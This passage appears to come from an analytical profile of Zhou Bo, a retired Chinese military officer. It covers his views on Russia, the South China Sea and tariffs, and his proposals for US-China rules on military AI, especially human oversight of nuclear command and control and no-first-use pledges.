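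Interviewers have pressed him hardest on Russia. Peaple asked why China, if it believes in non-interference, had not been more forceful with a country that invaded its neighbour. Zhou himself used the word "invasion", which Chinese officials avoid. He answered that Beijing had called for respect for sovereignty as soon as the war began, and that this is the Chinese way of criticising Russia. He then gave the more practical reason that if China condemned Russia, it would lose a friend and the United States would still come back to compete with it. The second answer is more convincing, and with it he concedes that China put interest before principle. He also argued that one should presume a civilian use for exports that have both civilian and military uses, as with oil. That presumption is weak when the buyer is fighting a large war, and Zhou himself says that China now sells Russia the same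 goods in larger quantities.

Peaple also asked whether China should be less aggressive in the South China Sea, given how dangerous Zhou thinks the area is. Zhou replied that only China and the United States could end up fighting there, because China and the Southeast Asian states had ruled out force in a 2002 declaration. In his book he writes that the Chinese coast guard's water cannons, which it used against Philippine ships in 2024, are "not exactly use of force". But the Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States, so a conflict between China and the Philippines is harder to separate from one between China and the United States than he suggests.

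Slezkine had more trouble getting an answer on tariffs. He asked several times what was wrong with them in principle, given that China also uses its economic power for its own ends. Zhou said that trade benefits both sides and that Trump had started the fight. He then moved on to NATO, saying he thought Trump was right to make Europeans pay more. Slezkine asked why America should rebalance its relations with Europe but not with China. Zhou pointed to the decline of American power, which may explain the policy but does not show that the tariffs are unjustified.

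Hurst twice calls Zhou an insider in its blurbs, but he claims less for himself. At the Hong Kong lunch he said that even at his seniority he did not know how China might pursue reunification, and that speculating would be meaningless. When Peaple asked about the dismissals of senior PLA officers, Zhou said he was "just like you" and would have known nothing without reading the reports. Wei Fenghe, who had been defence minister during Zhou's last two years at the ministry, was among the men the party expelled, in 2024. Zhou may have been discreet, but his answer is also believable because he spent his career in liaison work.

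## How he came to write about artificial intelligence

Zhou writes about artificial intelligence a paragraph or two at a time, usually towards the end of a piece on how China and the United States can avoid a military clash. He does not seem to have published an article devoted to it. His ideas on the subject come largely from a dialogue between his employer and the Brookings Institution.

### The dialogue with Brookings

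CISS and Brookings began a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts and former officials) in October 2019, while Zhou was still in the PLA. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) made the talks public fourteen months later. Fu Ying was by then chairperson of CISS, and John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, was president of Brookings. The first three rounds each lasted a day and took place in Beijing, in Munich in February 2020, and online that October.

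The participants discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack, how to keep humans in charge of them, what data their developers may use, and what rules the two countries could promote. The Chinese side suggested grading weapons on five levels of autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated. Both teams affirmed that such weapons should comply with international law and operate under human oversight, though they spoke as experts and not for their governments. Fu thought a total ban was unachievable and the militarisation of AI "all but inevitable", so she wanted rules for its use. Allen argued that most of the weapons were still immature, and that armed forces would be much less willing to give them up once they had paid for them and built them into their plans.

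*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the talks had reached fourteen rounds by June 2026. Much of the work concerned vocabulary. Brookings (2024) describes two parallel glossaries of AI terms, one American and one Chinese, which let each side see what the other means by a word. Zhou had run into the same difficulty with *anquan*, which Chinese speakers use for both AI safety and AI security.

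It is unclear whether Zhou, who cites the dialogue, ever took part in it, but the available evidence suggests he did not. Fu and Allen do not name the other participants, and no later account mentions him attending a meeting. He joined CISS in 2020, after the first round and possibly after the second. As a retired officer with good English, he would have been an obvious choice for later rounds. But when Zhou mentions Allen in his own writing, he introduces him only as the president of Brookings. Zhou does not mention attending the dialogue, although he readily describes the delegation he led to the Pentagon in 2013.

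### Eight pages in the collected essays

The index of Zhou's 2025 collection lists artificial intelligence on eight pages, which belong to five articles. The neighbouring entries make it possible to identify most of them:

- **Pages 195–6** almost certainly come from "The Future of the PLA", the Foreign Policy essay that grew out of his 2018 talk in London. Its passing reference to an "intelligent military" is his earliest known mention of AI.
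- **Page 33** belongs to an article that is harder to place. The Trump administration and Wei Fenghe, who became defence minister in 2018, appear on the pages just before it, so it could be older than the 2021 column.
- **Pages 87–8** match a South China Morning Post column that CISS reposted on 8 February 2021.
- **Page 248** fits his early 2023 column on the South China Sea. It is the only page in the book with an entry for Brookings, and it has one for CISS as well, so he probably mentions the dialogue there.
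- **Pages 26–7** seem to come from an earlier version of his 2025 brief for the Toda Peace Institute, probably written in 2024.

Zhou (2021) makes his first known argument about AI in the column *US and China should learn from the Cold War*. It starts from an October 2020 meeting at which American and Chinese defence officials, who had previously discussed only accidents, first discussed crises. He argues that the Cold War did not turn into open war because its two sides maintained professional contact and kept adding confidence-building measures. As the PLA catches up with the US military, he wants to extend such measures to cyber operations, AI and space.

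He is fairly specific about cyber operations. He proposes that neither China nor the United States attack critical networks such as military command systems, and suggests that the two might eventually exchange lists of off-limits targets. He writes only two sentences of his own about AI. He argues that if nobody can prevent its use in weapons, the two countries could lead in building international norms and reducing the risks, and that they should do so soon, while AI is "still a nascent development".

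Zhou then gives Allen's argument about the drawbacks of turning back, in nearly the same words Allen had used less than two months earlier. His premise, that states should regulate military AI because they cannot stop it, is also Fu's. The column adds little to their arguments except to put AI on a list that Zhou had been compiling since 2013.

A month later he devoted a whole column, *To avoid the folly of a US-China space race* (Zhou, 2021), to space. It discusses a problem that AI shares. Most of the technology has both civilian and military uses, so nobody can agree on what counts as a weapon. Even a satellite that can manoeuvre close to another one is a potential threat. Zhou proposes "mutually assured vulnerability": if every major space power accepts that it has too much to lose in orbit, they might agree by treaty to deploy no weapons there. He has not tried anything similar for AI,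 and it would be harder, because other governments cannot observe software the way they can watch a rocket launch.

For some time afterwards, AI came up mainly because others raised it. *Zhou Bo in BBC interview*, Tsinghua CISS's summary of an interview from around the end of 2021, shows the BBC listing AI among the Chinese advances that worry Western observers and mentioning the Pentagon's view that China is committed to "intelligentized" warfare. The summary quotes Zhou only on the navy and China's peaceful intentions.

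The 2023 column returned to the Cold War model. Chan reports in *Would a Cold War-style agreement help prevent China-US tensions from escalating?* that Zhou urged the Chinese and American militaries to build confidence in "new fields" after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane flew within metres of each other on 21 December 2022. A former Pentagon official who had managed military relations with China replied that the level of tension made the historical comparison doubtful. That objection would also apply to AI, though relations between Washington and Moscow were also tense when they made their own agreements.

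### From AI in general to nuclear weapons

In November 2023 Xi Jinping and President Biden met in San Francisco and agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which first met in Geneva in May 2024. Zhou gave an interview to the South China Morning Post on 29 April, a few weeks before the Geneva meeting. Tsinghua CISS's *China Forum Expert Zhou Bo Talks to SCMP* does not give the year, but the references to the war in Gaza and to Western hesitation over aid for Ukraine point to 2024.

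Zhou told the newspaper that Russia's performance in Ukraine showed how much warfare had changed and that AI could play a key role in future conflicts. He said China and the United States therefore had to make sure that nobody applied it to key military areas, including nuclear weapons. This goes further than his 2021 column, in which he accepted that AI would enter weapons and asked only for norms. But the wording is his employer's paraphrase, and "key military areas" could be read broadly or narrowly. In the same interview he called on the nuclear powers to work towards a consensus on no first use.

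He developed that second idea in August in *The U.S. and China Can Lead the Way on Nuclear Threat Reduction* (Zhou, 2024), the essay that contains his proposed bargain between NATO and Russia. The essay does not mention AI, but his later argument about AI depends on it. Zhou argues that abolition is out of reach because no nuclear-armed state has signed the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. He considers reductions nearly as unlikely, since Russia has suspended its part in the last treaty limiting Russian and American arsenals and China's stockpile grew from an estimated 410 warheads to 500 in a year. But he thinks governments that will not limit the number of weapons may still agree on when to use them.

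He cites as a precedent the June 1998 agreement between China and the United States not to target their nuclear weapons at each other. It came shortly after the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests that he later studied in Canberra. He admits that it was "largely" symbolic and that nobody could verify it, but he credits it with leading to a joint statement in May 2000, in which all five permanent members of the Security Council said they were not targeting anyone. Russia and China have already promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, and he thinks Beijing and Washington could do the same.

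### The Toda brief

Zhou's Toda brief of July 2025, which began as a paper for a meeting in Tokyo that February, contains his fullest discussion of AI, though it takes up only about one paragraph. The brief proposes sixteen measures for making relations between China and the United States manageable. Most concern incidents at sea, crisis communication and Taiwan, and two mention AI. Under one, the two countries would cooperate wherever they can, "notably in AI, Cyber and outer space". Under the other, they would ensure "absolute human oversight" of any use of AI in nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems through which leaders decide on and order a nuclear strike. The last two measures are a mutual pledge not to attack critical command systems, which he had also proposed in 2021, and talks on no first use.

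Zhou contrasts US-China relations with the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow feared a nuclear exchange above all and so had to limit and verify each other's stockpiles. China has about 600 warheads by the estimate he uses, roughly a tenth of the American total, and he thinks its first priority with the United States should be a habit of regular talks. He calls this "trust but talk", after Ronald Reagan's "trust but verify". He believes that cooperation keeps competition healthy and that the two countries, as the strongest nations, have a duty to lead in writing the rules for new fields such as AI.

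He then turns to the dialogue that Xi and Biden had agreed on in San Francisco. He writes that human oversight of nuclear command is "presumably the most important principle" for it, but doesn't say why. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who used to run the Pentagon's AI centre, gives some reasons in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). A leader who has to decide whether to fire before incoming missiles land may have only minutes. People under that kind of pressure tend to trust machines too much, and an error in one system can spread through others before anyone notices.

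Zhou writes that before Beijing and Washington can talk about AI in nuclear command, each has to explain its own system to the other, and he does not expect that in the foreseeable future. He adds that if China is indeed enlarging its arsenal, the disparity will shrink and Beijing could take a more active attitude to nuclear talks. His doubt seems to rest on the view that the side with fewer weapons has more to lose by revealing how it controls them. His argument also makes a Chinese build-up a route to arms control, which fits what he told The Wire China about the arsenal but will not persuade many people in Washington.

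For now, he considers no first use of nuclear weapons the more realistic subject. China has advocated it for decades, and Russia's threats over Ukraine have made the issue urgent. He concedes that the United States will not accept it easily, because its allies want the protection of American nuclear weapons.

### What the presidents agreed in 2024

Part of this argument was out of date by the time the brief came out. In November 2024, Xi and Biden met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, without either side explaining its command system to the other. Zhou mentions the San Francisco meeting but not this one, a strange omission given that he calls human oversight the most important principle to agree on.

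The obstacle Zhou described still applies to the harder task of addressing the wider integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications, which both countries have been exploring. The Lima agreement was non-binding, and RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that it referred only to decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Jamestown Foundation likewise calls the wider integration far more complex than keeping a human in the loop, since AI could do anything from processing early warnings to autonomous targeting.

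According to Shanahan, American doctrine gives nuclear command five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing the forces that carry it out. The presidents dealt only with the decision, while Zhou's measure covers all five because it refers to "any application of AI". Checking such a promise would require knowing a great deal about the other side's equipment, and the US Air Force alone has more than a hundred separate nuclear command systems. Shanahan worries even more about ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems outside the nuclear network, because AI in those could shape what leaders believe without their knowing it.

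But two governments can make a promise without being able to check it, as Zhou argues elsewhere. He praises the 1998 agreement on nuclear targeting although nobody could verify it, and no first use is just as hard to verify. If he accepts unverifiable nuclear pledges, he needs to explain why a pledge on AI should require disclosure first. His proposal to exchange lists of protected cyber targets raises the opposite problem, because the pledge itself would require each side to tell the other which of its networks matter most.

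The events of 2024 also count against Zhou's view that no first use is a nearer goal than human control of nuclear decisions. That year an American president accepted human control, which required no change of policy from the United States or China. The United States has never accepted no first use, and Zhou explains why it would be reluctant to.

A no-first-use pledge would not replace human oversight. A government that has made the pledge may still retaliate, and if a faulty system reports an attack that has not happened, the government may launch first in the belief that it is retaliating. Zhou does not argue this, but the pledge would help more if governments also agreed to wait until an attack had landed before retaliating, because they would then have less need for fast machines.

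AI could also weaken his long-standing claim that every nuclear power can safely make a no-first-use pledge. A country that promises not to strike first needs weapons that will survive an enemy's first strike. Shanahan warns that AI may become good enough at tracking submarines and mobile launchers to undermine confidence in their survival. That would be a bigger worry for China than for the United States, because China has the smaller arsenal.

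### Rules for two powers

In 2026, Zhou has spoken more about who leads in AI than about what to do with it. When Peter Slezkine asked him about AI at the end of the Stimson Center's *What China Wants* (2026), Zhou said that it was already changing everyone's life and gave arms sales as an example. China is now the fourth-largest arms exporter, but he expects it and the United States to dominate the market, because both lead in applying AI and wars will rely increasingly on drones. Indonesia was buying French Rafale fighters as well as Chinese J-10s. He thought that the Rafales might take five years to arrive and the pilots another five to train, and that by then perhaps a third of military aircraft would be drones.

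He did not sound alarmed by this, and he mentioned with apparent approval a Chinese air force video of a J-20 fighter flying in formation with a drone. His attitude seems hard to reconcile with his April 2024 interview, unless the "key military areas" he wanted to protect from AI exclude air combat.

In May 2026 Xi and Donald Trump met in Beijing and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xiao and colleagues call this a resumption, since Biden and Xi had started one in 2023. The dialogue provides the regular talks Zhou asks for, and the two governments could agree to it without disclosing anything, but it is not yet clear that they will discuss nuclear command. His colleague Sun Chenghao, writing in the same CISS report, thinks transparency on nuclear weapons will remain difficult in the near term, which supports Zhou's caution. But Sun draws a different conclusion from this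 difficulty. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and would build on the Lima agreement by asking Britain, France and Russia to join and by examining each step of a nuclear decision to find where the risks lie.

Zhou spoke about AI again in mid-2026, when Robin Geiss, the director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, lectured at Tsinghua. Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that Geiss conceded that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now and suggested a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define. He wanted China and the United States to take it up. Zhou said that the two countries, as the dominant AI powers, should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe. Yang does not report what Zhou thought of the moratorium.

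He had made the same point in 2021, without the remark about Europe. His view of who can make rules work is reasonable, but it gives other countries little say in them. Sun is careful to deny that cooperation between the two countries would amount to a "G2". Zhou has not said what the rules should contain, beyond human oversight of nuclear command and the loosely worded "key military areas".

Zhou does not write about alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, or about testing models for dangerous abilities or the companies that build them. Others at CISS cover some of these subjects. The June 2026 report, whose five authors do not include Zhou, discusses biological risks, disinformation and artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can learn and reason across many fields. In its first essay, the centre's deputy director, Xiao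 Qian, mentions the danger that humans might lose control of advanced AI. Zhou has come closest to that subject in his answer to Slezkine, when he said that "we are not fully sure how it might evolve itself".
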